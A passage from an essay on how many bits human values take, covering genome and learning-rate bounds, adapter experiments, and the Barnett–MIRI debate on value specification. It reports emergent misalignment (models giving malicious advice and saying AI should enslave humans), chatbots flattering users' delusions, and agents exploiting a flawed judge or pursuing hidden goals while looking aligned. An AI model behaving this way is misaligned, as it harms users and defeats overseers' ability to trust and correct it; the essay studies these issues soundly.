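$$K(D) \leq K(L) + K(E) + c$$

where $c$ is small by comparison. This assumes that a computer could simulate the learner, but it doesn't assume that the adult knows any principles. It therefore vindicates Jackson, Pettit and Smith on the existence of a finite description. How long that description is remains open. If a child learns "cruel" from a hundred stories of 1,000 characters each, then 800,000 bits are enough for a reader who already has the child's mind. They might be far more than enough, or there might be no way to save much.

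Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make a stronger claim, quoted in *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), that practical wisdom involves a "finite and manageable set" of principles that together codify all of morality. Learnability supports "finite", but "manageable" needs a separate argument. "All of morality" is also doubtful, since critics point out that a wise person may fail in completely new circumstances. The inequality covers only what somebody has learned, so it would hold even if no finite set of principles could explain every moral truth.

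A description can exist without anyone being able to put it into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called knowledge of this sort *tacit* and said that "we can know more than we can tell". We recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't say how. Polanyi also discussed cyclists, who keep their balance by steering into the direction of a fall. For a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve they need is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. That rule fits on one line, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. The length of a description doesn't determine whether people can put it into words, since a tax code is very long but consists entirely of words.

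As with the plural *-s*, a person's inability to state what they value is weak evidence that a description of their values would be long. But somebody analysed cycling from outside and found its rule, while philosophers have looked for a rule behind moral judgement for over two thousand years without agreeing on one.

Machine learning at least partly answers Tsu's question about how anyone picks up a complex pattern they can't state. In *The Rise of Particulars*, Weinberger (2024) observes that a trained model often retains more of the complex patterns in its examples than a human mind can grasp, and applies them to new inputs. Garfield's premise that a learnable pattern must be short and clear is therefore false of machines, and it is hard to see why it should be true of brains. Engineers store such a model as a file. The combined size of that file and the short program that runs it is an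 upper bound on the length of the pattern, even if nobody could ever state the file's contents as a principle.

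## How many bits human values take

Nobody can directly measure how many bits a brain holds, but whatever a person knows or wants must have come from the newborn learner and what later taught it. An adult's dispositions $D$ therefore take no more bits than the learner $L$ and the record of what taught it $E$ combined, apart from a small constant $c$: $K(D) \leq K(L) + K(E) + c$. Upper limits on $K(L)$ and $K(E)$ give an upper limit on values, because a program that reproduces all of a person's dispositions also reproduces the ones we call values.

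### What fits in a genome

DNA has four bases, so each base pair takes two bits. *The complete sequence of a human genome* gives 3,054,815,472 base pairs for the 22 numbered chromosomes and the X, and adding the Y brings the total to about 3.1 billion. That is about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

If evolution gave us our values, as *Thou Art Godshatter* argues, we must have inherited them through the genome. Our inborn values must therefore fit in 775 megabytes, along with the instructions for building kidneys, bones and an immune system. This limit is low by machine learning standards. A language model with 32 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 64 gigabytes.

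Much of the genome seems to do little, so the true figure is probably lower still. Selection removes harmful mutations, so a position that matters tends to stay the same from one species to the next. Geneticists call such positions *constrained* and find them by comparing species. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, which compares 240 species, puts about 13 per cent of the human genome under some degree of constraint, or roughly 100 megabytes. A strict threshold leaves 100,651,377 bases, which is 3.53 per cent of the genome, or 25 megabytes. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* finds 3.1 per cent constrained across primates, and 7.1 per cent across mammals at the same thresholds.

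These smaller figures are less certain than the 775 megabytes. The percentage depends on the threshold and on the species compared. DNA that changed recently and matters only in humans may also fail to register as constrained, and that is where one would look for whatever is peculiar to human values. Any compressor would still save some space without identifying constrained DNA, because about three quarters of the 238 million base pairs that the complete sequence added or corrected are satellites, which are short sequences repeated many times.

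A genome can build a person only inside a fertilised egg, which already contains the machinery for reading it. Strictly speaking, then, 775 megabytes is a conditional description length, given an egg. The egg is complicated, but a mouse's egg contains much the same machinery, so the human egg probably holds little information about what people in particular want.

### What genes can point to

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't specify most values directly, however much information they can hold. For example, to hard-code a fear of death, genes would have to build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death. But people learn the concept of death, and the brain cells that come to encode it probably can't be located from the DNA. Engineers who want an AI system to value trees have the same problem.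 They can't write code before training that will count the trees in the system's model of the world, because nobody yet knows how the network will represent a tree.

The senses are different because the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so genes could wire a crude detector for cute faces to them and connect the detector to reward. Turner infers that genes supply fairly simple machinery, such as learning rules and reward circuits, and that people's values come from what this machinery learns. A comment on *The heritability of human values*, a post critical of shard theory, quotes Pope and Turner as denying that values are "an incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set" of drives.

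Turner considers the possibility that learned concepts form in predictable places in the brain, but people blind from birth are evidence against it. If the concept of a person always formed at a certain position relative to the visual areas, for instance, an inborn circuit could connect to it there. People blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place, yet they still care about other people.

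Critics in the comments think evolution found ways around the problem. One points to imprinting, in which a newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and then learns what she looks like. The inborn detector only has to pick out the right learned circuit at one stage of development, so it can be much simpler than the concept it selects. It fails when the first moving thing is a person. Another critic notes that living things regulated hunger and avoided danger long before they had brains like ours, so genes could attach new learning to old signals from inside the body without finding anything in a learned picture of the world. Turner agreed that evolution did not start from scratch, but he still put the chance that genes directly access several interesting mental events at 4 per cent, then 8, and later 3.

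Whichever side is right, the size of the genome limits how much information inborn values can contain, but those may be only a small part of adult values. A duckling's genes encode a rule for finding its mother but nothing about her markings. If human genes work in a similar way, the genome doesn't limit what experience adds. A description of the inborn part alone would capture a newborn's values, which are not the values people hope to give a machine.

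### A lifetime of learning

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collect measurements of how fast people take in information and act on it. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. A Rubik's cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and a record-holder who solved one blindfolded had inspected it for 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits a second. The rate is about 18 bits a second for memorising a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, and about 5 for memorising binary digits for five minutes. Reading and recognising objects are faster, at roughly 30 to 50 bits a second, but Zheng and Meister give 10 as the typical order of magnitude.

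Sixteen waking hours a day for 20 years is about 420 million seconds. At 10 bits a second, a person could learn 4.2 billion bits in that time, or about 525 megabytes. Zheng and Meister assume that a person learns at the same rate day and night for 100 years, and get about 30 billion bits, which is less than four gigabytes.

The rate counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that hitting a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while hitting the same key harder, or blinking between keystrokes, does not. The senses receive far more than this. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit 1.6 gigabits a second. Even at one gigabit a second, a record of what a person saw over 20 years would take about 50 petabytes. Strictly speaking, that record is the $E$ in the inequality. The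 figure of 4.2 billion bits can replace it only if the rest of the record does not affect what the person is disposed to do.

According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious learning using an experiment that raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges in only about 40 degrees of the usual 180-degree range of orientations, and the visual parts of their brains partly reorganised to match. A kitten that adapted perfectly would have learned $\log_2(180/40)$, or about two bits.

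That is a fair answer for vision, where one statistic applies across the whole visual field, but it is less convincing for values. A child learns many separate things, such as how the family treats guests, when teasing has gone too far and which promises people really expect one another to keep, and may not be able to report any of them. Zheng and Meister concede that unconscious stimuli could conceivably get around the limit, though they know of no convincing proposal for how. So 4.2 billion bits is a reasonable estimate of what a person learns in 20 years, but it has not been proven to be a maximum.

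Counting synapses gives a safer upper limit. The brain has about $10^{14}$ of them, and at 5 bits for the strength of each they could store $5 \times 10^{14}$ bits, which Zheng and Meister round to 50 terabytes. This includes anything learned unconsciously, as long as the brain stores it in synapses. It also includes the effects of chance, which the sum of genes and learning leaves out. Identical twins don't have identical brains, because some of the wiring depends on chance as the brain grows. A description of human values in general presumably wouldn't have to record such accidents, though a description of one person might.

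### How loose the ceilings are

The genome and 20 years of learning together come to 10.4 billion bits, or 1.3 gigabytes. This upper limit is large enough to hold more than a million copies of the assistant's 150-word paragraph, so it is consistent with the complexity of value thesis. It doesn't support the thesis, though, because values that fit in 1.3 gigabytes may also fit in one line.

This is a very loose ceiling for values because it covers everything a person inherits or learns, including how to digest milk, ride a bicycle and recognise a cousin's voice. For language alone, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, roughly estimated that an average English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about how the language works, or nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years. At 10 bits a second, a waking day has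 room for 576,000 bits, and learning English uses about a three-hundredth of them.

| What the figure covers | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12.5 million | 1.5 MB |
| Strongly constrained part of the genome | 200 million | 25 MB |
| Learning at 10 bits a second, 16 hours a day for 20 years | 4.2 billion | 525 MB |
| The whole genome | 6.2 billion | 775 MB |
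| Learning at the same rate for 100 years without sleep | 30 billion | under 4 GB |
| All the synapses in a brain (Zheng and Meister) | $5 \times 10^{14}$ | 50 TB |

Human values could take fewer bits than language or many more, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for them that is widely accepted. The two also overlap, since Mollica and Piantadosi attribute most of their total for language to the meanings of words, including "fair" and "cruel", and very little to grammar. As with Frankena's list, most of the length comes from spelling out what the terms mean. Someone can know what "cruel" means without minding cruelty, but a description of a person who minds it can be much shorter if the reader already knows the word.

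All these figures are for one person. If "human values" means the values of everyone alive, the genetic part hardly grows, since people differ at only a tiny fraction of sites in the genome. The learned part could grow a great deal, depending on how much of what people learn about right and wrong is shared.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A pretrained language model already contains a great deal of information about people, so description lengths given such a model are much shorter. The measurements of these lengths come from a debate about training. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, according to which a language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training determines which formats it uses with people. They had found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions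 well. "Alignment" here means fitting a model to a task, whether or not the task involves values, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues prefer to say that a model is "adapted".

Other researchers objected that on many tasks performance goes on improving with much more training than this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace the disagreement to vague terms such as "knowledge", and use task complexity to replace them. On their reading, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high $C(T_\delta)$ but a low $C(T_\delta|\theta)$, which means that they take a long program without the model's weights $\theta$ and a short one with them. They define the information that a model contains about a task as the difference:

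$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta|\theta)$$

This can't be negative, because a program can ignore the model. It also can't exceed $K(\theta)$, the complexity of the weights, by more than a small constant, because a program without access to the model could always include a copy of them. Nobody can measure it more precisely than that, because estimating $C(T_\delta)$ would mean finding the shortest program that solves, say, school mathematics problems written in plain English, without using a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only $C(T_\delta|\theta)$ and consider it plausible that $C(T_\delta)$ is large. They report the whole trade-off between program length and score rather than setting a length below which a program counts as superficial.

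### Three ways to write a short program

One way is to put training examples into the program. When the program runs, it fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The examples take up little space because the model helps to compress them. In *arithmetic coding*, a word to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with probability close to 1 takes almost none. The program uses the same model to decompress each batch of examples before training on it.

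Another is to train the model beforehand and store the result as an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original ones unchanged. A full change to a weight matrix with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs would need $d_{in} \times d_{out}$ numbers. An adapter of *rank* $r$ describes a more limited change with $r \times (d_{in} + d_{out})$ numbers, usually stored at 16 bits each. One method that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried also learns how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them.

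The remaining method leaves the weights unchanged and puts a compressed prompt before every question. The prompt consists of a few solved examples, sometimes with a written explanation of the task.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits of the Python script and of the data or weights it loads. They treat all software libraries as part of the machine, so libraries add no bits, and the scripts themselves take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits. They also don't count the work of finding a good program, so an adapter trained on 395,000 examples has the same length as an equally large one trained on ten.

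### What the measurements found

Vergara-Browne and colleagues used three open models, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two versions of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion), each from the end of its first stage of pretraining. The tasks were solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), translating English to French, and following instructions such as "do not use commas" (IFEval).

Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In instruction following, all three models reached their best scores with larger programs, slightly over $10^7$ bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. By comparison, pretraining had used tens of terabytes of text.

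The shortest good programs were mostly prompts, the mid-length ones mostly sets of examples, and the longest ones mostly adapters. A prompting script alone takes 3,704 bits, so if the 4,358-bit program was a prompt, as its length suggests, only about 650 bits of it were specific to mathematics problems. That is hardly enough to teach arithmetic, so Olmo3-32B could probably already do most of the arithmetic and needed to be shown what kind of answer was expected.

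The remaining points took far more bits. Olmo3-32B needed about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as many, to gain another six points and reach 78.4 per cent, and longer programs gave no substantial improvement. SmolLM3 stopped improving on mathematics only at about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Its three billion parameters take up almost as much space at 16 bits each, so a program of that length could hold a complete new set of weights.

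Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent in mathematics and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent in instruction following. With post-trained models, programs longer than about $10^4$ bits made little difference to scores, but reaching the pretrained Olmo3-7B's best scores took 5 million bits in mathematics and 25 million in instruction following.

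Post-training put the missing bits into the models' weights. It used about 150 gigabytes of text for SmolLM3 and 180 for Olmo3, including training data for both of these tasks, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the drop. When a short prompt gets good conduct from a commercial assistant, much of the credit may belong to people who earlier wrote and rated examples for it. The length of that prompt is a description length given both their work and the pretraining.

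These lengths are all upper bounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to lower them by combining stored examples with a few trained weights. This failed, but they could not tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the method was poor.

### From test scores to values

None of these tasks tests values, since a mathematics problem has one right answer and a few lines of code can check a text for commas. But the method of storing examples suggests how to set an upper limit on the bits needed for something closer to values, the behavior of the assistant that learned from rated conversations.

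Suppose engineers train a policy from a pretrained model, using 50,000 requests of 300 characters each. The model writes two answers to each request, and a rater chooses the better one. At one bit per character, the requests take 15 million bits. The answers take none, because rerunning the training with the same random numbers reproduces them. The choices, which are the only record of what the raters preferred, take at most one bit each, or 50,000 bits (about six kilobytes) in total. Given the pretrained model, the whole policy can therefore be described in about 15 million bits, or just under two megabytes.

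The inequality for human learners also applies here, with the pretrained model in place of the newborn. It explains why counting changed weights can exaggerate how much information fine-tuning adds. Other researchers have compressed the difference that fine-tuning makes to about one bit per parameter, which for SmolLM3 would be 3 billion bits, but the largest dataset that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used takes about 30 million bits.

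The calculation assumes that engineers can repeat the training exactly. The two megabytes describe the assistant as it is, including whatever it learned from the raters' mistakes, so they describe human values only as far as the assistant's behavior matches them. Even so, two megabytes is less than a six-hundredth of the 1.3 gigabytes for genes and learning, and researchers disagree about what such reductions mean for alignment.

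### Small changes with broad effects

Some experiments measure something like values. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a single rank-1 adapter can produce the effect. Such an adapter consists of two lists of numbers, one specifying a pattern of activity inside the network and the other specifying what to add when that pattern is present. For a matrix with 14,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, about the size found in a model with 14 billion parameters, the lists total 19,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up about 304,000 bits,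 or 38 kilobytes. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the same group used nine such adapters and extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activity of one misaligned model. Removing that direction from models trained on other harmful data also reduced their misaligned behavior.

A change of 38 kilobytes can therefore shift a model's conduct across a wide range of subjects, probably because the model has already learned a general representation of bad conduct from the many villains, swindlers and cynics in its pretraining text. The adapter only has to strengthen this representation rather than encode it from scratch, much as ten bits are enough to pick one record out of 1,024 on a disk.

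The same comparison shows that this establishes little about good values. Ten bits can pick out the record one wants only if it is among the 1,024, and correcting an inexact record may take many more. The adapter experiments show that a few bits can shift a model toward broadly worse behavior, and that removing a direction can undo much of the damage, which mostly restores the model's earlier behavior. Nobody has shown that an equally small change could give a model a particular person's values, including that person's view of when one must break a confidence.

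An average score can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves an unusual and serious confidence, and the assistant mishandles every one of them. Its score falls by only a thousandth of a percentage point, and a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 99 per cent chance of including no such case. Yet mistakes in these cases may do the most harm. A program might need one more clause to handle them correctly, or many thousands of exceptions. The curves of length against score don't show which, because they stop well short of 99.999 per cent.

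## Whether language models have made values easy to specify

A short program can send a language model a description of an outcome, along with the question of whether the outcome is good, and return the answer. The program takes a few thousand bits, not counting the model. If the answers are good enough, this program specifies human values, and the people who expected that to be hard were wrong. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a similar argument against MIRI. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misunderstood which part of the problem they thought was hard.

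### Barnett's argument

Barnett drew on a 2017 talk by Soares about the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares considered the scene fairly realistic for fiction about AI, partly because Mickey's objective leaves out other things he cares about. Soares divided the problem into finding the right objective and making the system pursue it. Barnett argued that MIRI had treated both parts as hard, and that finding the right objective had turned out to be easier than MIRI implied.

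That first part is the *value specification* problem, which is the problem of stating or pinpointing what is good in a form that engineers can make an AI system pursue. Barnett held that a solution has to be explicit. A system that understood human values perfectly could still be useless as a specification, because it might lie about them or stay silent. People need a function that evaluates any outcome they describe.

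GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, seemed to him close to such a function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and he thought it judged outcomes about as well as an average person. It also generally did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else. Nobody had written these judgements into it by hand. Ben Garfinkel had raised a similar objection to the classic arguments before GPT-4 existed. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he points out that engineers already train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters without being able to specify either skill precisely, and he asks why human preferences should be different.

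Barnett's claim was narrower than many readers took it to be. He denied claiming either that MIRI had expected AI systems not to understand human values or that GPT-4 cared about maximising them. He thought specification was not yet completely solved, and he counted a solution as adequate if it was about as good as human judgement. He also listed other problems that might be very hard even if specification were solved, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

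He also did not claim that human values are simple. He later explained that his main point was that an explicit representation of them exists and is easy to consult. This fits the original thesis, which rules out only short goals that don't direct the AI to look elsewhere for what is good. A program that consults a language model is either very long, because it includes the model's weights, or short because it directs the AI to look elsewhere. One commenter added that if values come from the genome, it is no surprise that a language model, which is much larger, has room for them.

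### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting anything in particular into a system's preferences. On his account, the complexity of wishes makes that step more dangerous, because engineers have to transfer something intricate by a method that is already unreliable. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but can't be built for other reasons.

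Bensinger gave a reason to expect that a system could acquire accurate beliefs without acquiring good values. Reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, just as an astronomer with false beliefs can fail to find a planet, but it doesn't when a system has bad values. Training for general ability therefore corrects beliefs as a by-product, but developers have to target preferences directly.

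A critic replied that training can also penalize bad conduct. If half of a system's training examples reward good conduct, the system loses as much reward for bad conduct as for a mistake in arithmetic. Feedback also becomes more detailed as learning continues. A system that has learned never to lie will lose reward when it tells a murderer where his victim is hiding, and so it learns that lying is right in such cases.

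This is a good answer wherever raters recognise the right conduct, and it weakens Bensinger's claim that a system with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the rest. It doesn't deal with another of his cases, in which engineers want a system that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe but get one whose goal is to calculate digits of π. If the system believes that making diamonds is currently the best way to get more digits, perhaps because its makers reward diamonds, it will behave exactly as they hope, so no reward based on its behaviour can distinguish it from a system with the intended goal.

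Another participant restated the problem in terms of description length. A better model of the world shortens the description of every goal, including the bad ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that training favours short goals, so that each goal compatible with the training data has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its description length given the model's knowledge $\theta$. The odds of a good goal $g$ against a bad goal $b$ are then

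$$\frac{P(g)}{P(b)} = 2^{K(b|\theta) - K(g|\theta)}$$

If better knowledge shortens the description of the good goal from 10,020 bits to 120, and that of the other goal from 10,000 to 100, the odds against the good goal are still about a million to one, because its description is still 20 bits longer. Real training follows no such exact rule, and nobody knows which goal would be shorter. Learning from human text may make "help the user" unusually easy to encode. But the formula shows why a goal can have a short description given a language model, as several tasks did in the previous measurements, and still be an unlikely product of training.

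Some participants doubted that the distinction between knowing and caring applies neatly to GPT-4. It was trained to predict text, but it also carries out tasks, and they asked what evidence could show that it merely predicts human preferences without having any. MIRI's side had no test to offer. Vojta Kovařík, who sympathised with MIRI, took a more defensible position. He accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but said the difficulty was getting powerful systems to care *robustly*. They would have to care about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, extend them correctly to new situations, and keep to them under much stronger optimisation.

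### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter thought much of the exchange came from two uses of the phrase "human values." Barnett and most readers meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in various situations. MIRI meant what people would endorse after ideal reflection that included ideas and arguments nobody has had yet. The commenter wasn't sure the second sense was coherent.

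In the first sense, Barnett is largely right. Language models give ordinary moral judgements when asked, and in 2007 programs had no comparable source to consult. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is mostly about such judgements. Anyone can tell that a mother thrown into the air by an explosion has not been rescued, and Yudkowsky described what the wish leaves out as the judgements "you" would make.

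In the second sense, GPT-4 is much weaker evidence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that no training data could fully mark out the boundary of "good", because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would need full moral arguments to settle them. Answering them well would be more like making scientific discoveries than recalling what people usually say. Soares likewise thought that people's verdicts on ethical dilemmas, however good, don't contain what makes a future worth having.

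Which sense matters depends on what the system is for. Barnett noted that Yudkowsky had elsewhere asked only for an AI that very probably doesn't kill everyone, which hardly seems to require ideal reflection. Yudkowsky had also advised building AI systems for limited tasks before attempting one that runs everything. Ordinary judgement may be enough for an assistant that books travel, or even one that helps to cure a disease under close supervision, but a system with lasting control over the world needs more. Another commenter argued that being a good neighbour doesn't make someone a good judge or general, and that people have done very little careful thinking about how to use absolute power well.

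### Indirect goals

A goal can refer to the results of ideal reflection without spelling them out. "Do what people would want on reflection" has 39 characters, or 312 bits. It is an *indirect goal*, which Arbital calls "meta". The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, from 2004. It would have an AI act on what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", but only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree sufficiently.

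MIRI's side accepts that a goal could be short if it referred to human values indirectly. According to Arbital, a formula for working out human values from evidence could be much simpler than a statement of the values themselves, but by 2017 nobody had proposed a formal version that survived criticism. Soares goes further and thinks indirection is probably the right answer to the worry that describing goodness to a computer is an immense task. He thinks most of the remaining difficulty is in making a system pursue any chosen goal at all.

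Different readers may work out different things from the same 312 bits. Soares expects much worse results from pointing a superintelligence at a language model's picture of a human than from pointing it at a careful human. Small flaws in how the model imagines people reasoning would compound. Suppose reflection takes 1,000 steps, and at each step the model does what the person would have done 99.9 per cent of the time. The model would score 99.9 per cent on a test of single steps, but the chance that it never departs from the person's path is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. This isn't a forecast, because many departures would be harmless and good reflection corrects some of its own mistakes.

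People may also reach different values on reflection, as Wei Dai accepted. The condition about agreement handles this only by leaving the AI without instructions wherever they disagree. So somebody still has to decide whose reflection counts, how long it should run and which influences would corrupt it. A language model can give sensible opinions on these questions, but somebody also has to decide whether to rely on those opinions.

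### The pointers problem

In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that specifying what an indirect goal refers to is harder than it looks. He called this the *pointers problem*. People care about things in their own model of the world, many of which they never observe directly. A woman who wants her mother to be happy, for example, cares about her mother's state of mind, which she infers from phone calls. If engineers define the goal by what the daughter observes, a capable system can satisfy it by simulating the calls. If they define it by the physical world, they have to specify which arrangements of matter count as a happy mother. They could instead use the concept of happiness in the system's own model, but they would need to find that concept and show that it matches the daughter's. Some human concepts may not match anything. If a person sincerely wants to help ghosts,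 a system whose model contains no ghosts has no obvious way to act on that value.

In the 2023 discussion, Wentworth illustrated how a system could answer moral questions well without an accessible concept behind its answers. He imagined a machine that simulates the physics of the whole universe from a vast number of starting conditions. With enough data, it could predict how people would answer any moral question, but its internal model would consist of particles, with no component for kindness that an engineer could connect to a goal.

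Language models are probably more convenient than this machine. Researchers extracted a misalignment direction from one model and used it to change others, which shows that at least some broad concepts of conduct can be located in a model and used. But a direction that works on ordinary cases may still fail on unusual ones. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers often rely on patterns that do predict the correct label but mean nothing to people, which is one reason tiny changes to a picture can make them mislabel it. A learned concept of a good outcome might rest partly on such patterns.

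Barnett's own proposal shows where the pointing can fail. He suggested, with many caveats, that a language model could judge outcomes and its verdicts could be used as the reward for training an agent. He gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, asked which objective the agent would learn. It might aim at outcomes that the judge rates highly, outcomes that the judge would rate highly when working normally, or outcomes that are actually good. All three objectives produce the same behaviour in ordinary training. But if the agent later reads a paper containing a harmful piece of text that the judge, through some quirk, scores very highly, an agent with either of the first two objectives has a reason to produce that text, even after training has ended and rewards have stopped, and only an agent that aims at actually good outcomes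 has a reason not to.

### What the debate has added since

A year later, Barnett regretted some of his wording and restated the claim. He wrote that people had imagined an AI that would follow a slightly wrong instruction to a disastrous extreme, while language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend. The claim now covers what a system does as well as what it can say, so "it knows but doesn't care" is no longer a complete reply. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he accepts that GPT-4 being easy to align doesn't guarantee that systems smarter than people will be. He expects progress to continue because judging an action is usually easier than thinking of it, so people could evaluate a slightly smarter system, align it, and repeat the process with the next one.

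Yudkowsky and Soares restated their side in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training produces a messy mix of drives that happened to earn reward, and that these will lead to strange outcomes once a system has more options. As in *Thou Art Godshatter*, they mainly compare training to natural selection, and their example is people's taste for calorie-free sweeteners. In the book's online supplement, they apply the distinction between knowing and caring to chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. When someone describes such a user and asks what to do, the same chatbots recommend sleep and outside help.

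That example shows that a model's stated judgement can differ from its policy, so a good answer to a question about values is weak evidence of how the model will behave. It is less clear that strange drives are responsible. Raters who preferred flattering answers could have produced the same behaviour, and if so, better ratings might remove much of it.

Critics of the book find the comparison with natural selection misleading. No early animal had a concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have attached motivation to it. A language model learns human concepts from text before anyone trains its behavior, so training can use the model's existing concepts of honesty and kindness. This difference is important and probably the best reply to the book on this point. But training may still not select good motivations, because the same text also teaches the model about flatterers and frauds.

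### What would change each side's mind

Barnett asked his opponents to name a moral judgement that people can make but that models would still be unable to make by, say, 2028. A clear example would count against his view. Soares did not expect a model trained on nothing written after 1990 to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He thought this tested the relevant ability only indirectly, but he would take success as some evidence of original thought about values. Kovařík said he would become more optimistic if developers could make language models resist attempts to talk them out of their rules, without separate input and output filters.

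Success on everyday tasks does very little to change the views of MIRI's side, because they expect the serious failures to begin when systems make plans that people can't check. This frustrates their critics, because machine learning methods that work at one scale often keep working at the next. Kokotajlo's case suggests an experiment that could support either side. Researchers could train agents of increasing ability with a language model as the judge, then let each agent discover a harmful output that the judge wrongly scores highly. If more capable agents report the flaw more reliably, including when they have good reason to think nobody is watching, Yudkowsky and Soares should become more hopeful. If more capable agents exploit the flaw more often while still correctly answering that the output is harmful, Barnett should conclude that an explicit value function has solved less of the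 problem than he thought.

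## What an explicit goal leaves out of a trained policy

Suppose engineers build a second system from the assistant's one-paragraph goal, then miss the way the assistant used to behave and want it back exactly. The *loss* is the number of bits they would have to add to the paragraph to recover it. For a policy $\pi$ and an explicit goal $g$,

$$\text{loss}(g) = K(\pi|g)$$

In a two-part code, the information lost is the length of the list of exceptions. If the engineers also have a pretrained model with weights $\theta$, the loss is $K(\pi|g,\theta)$, which may be much smaller because the model can fill in some of what the goal statement $g$ omits.

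A goal can't save more bits than it contains. Apart from a small constant $c$, $K(\pi)$ is at most $K(g) + K(\pi|g)$, so

$$K(\pi|g) \geq K(\pi) - K(g) - c$$

The assistant's paragraph has 7,200 bits. If its policy takes a million bits to describe, the paragraph leaves out at least about 992,800 of them, however well it is worded. The same limit applies when the engineers have a pretrained model, as long as all three lengths are conditional on that model.

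### A rule that is right nine times in ten

A small policy might answer yes or no in each of 1,024 equally likely situations, and a short rule might match it in about 90 per cent of them but fail in the other 102. Encoding which situations the rule gets wrong takes $1024 \cdot H(0.1)$, or about 480 bits, where $H$ is the binary entropy. Listing all the policy's answers would take 1,024 bits. If the failures follow no pattern, the rule leaves out about 480 bits of information about the policy.

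If the rule takes 100 bits, the rule and its exceptions take 580 bits in total. The policy is therefore less complex than the bare list made it look, and knowing the rule saves only 100 of the 580 bits.

The loss falls to about 83 bits for a rule that is right in 99 per cent of situations, and to ten bits for a rule with a single exception. The loss grows with the number of possible responses. With 32 instead of two, each exception needs about five more bits to specify which response the policy gives, so the 90 per cent rule leaves out about 985 bits.

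When the failures do have a pattern, the explicit goal may leave out very little. For example, all 102 might be conversations with bereaved people, and adding one clause to the goal would then remove them.

### What the missing bits contain

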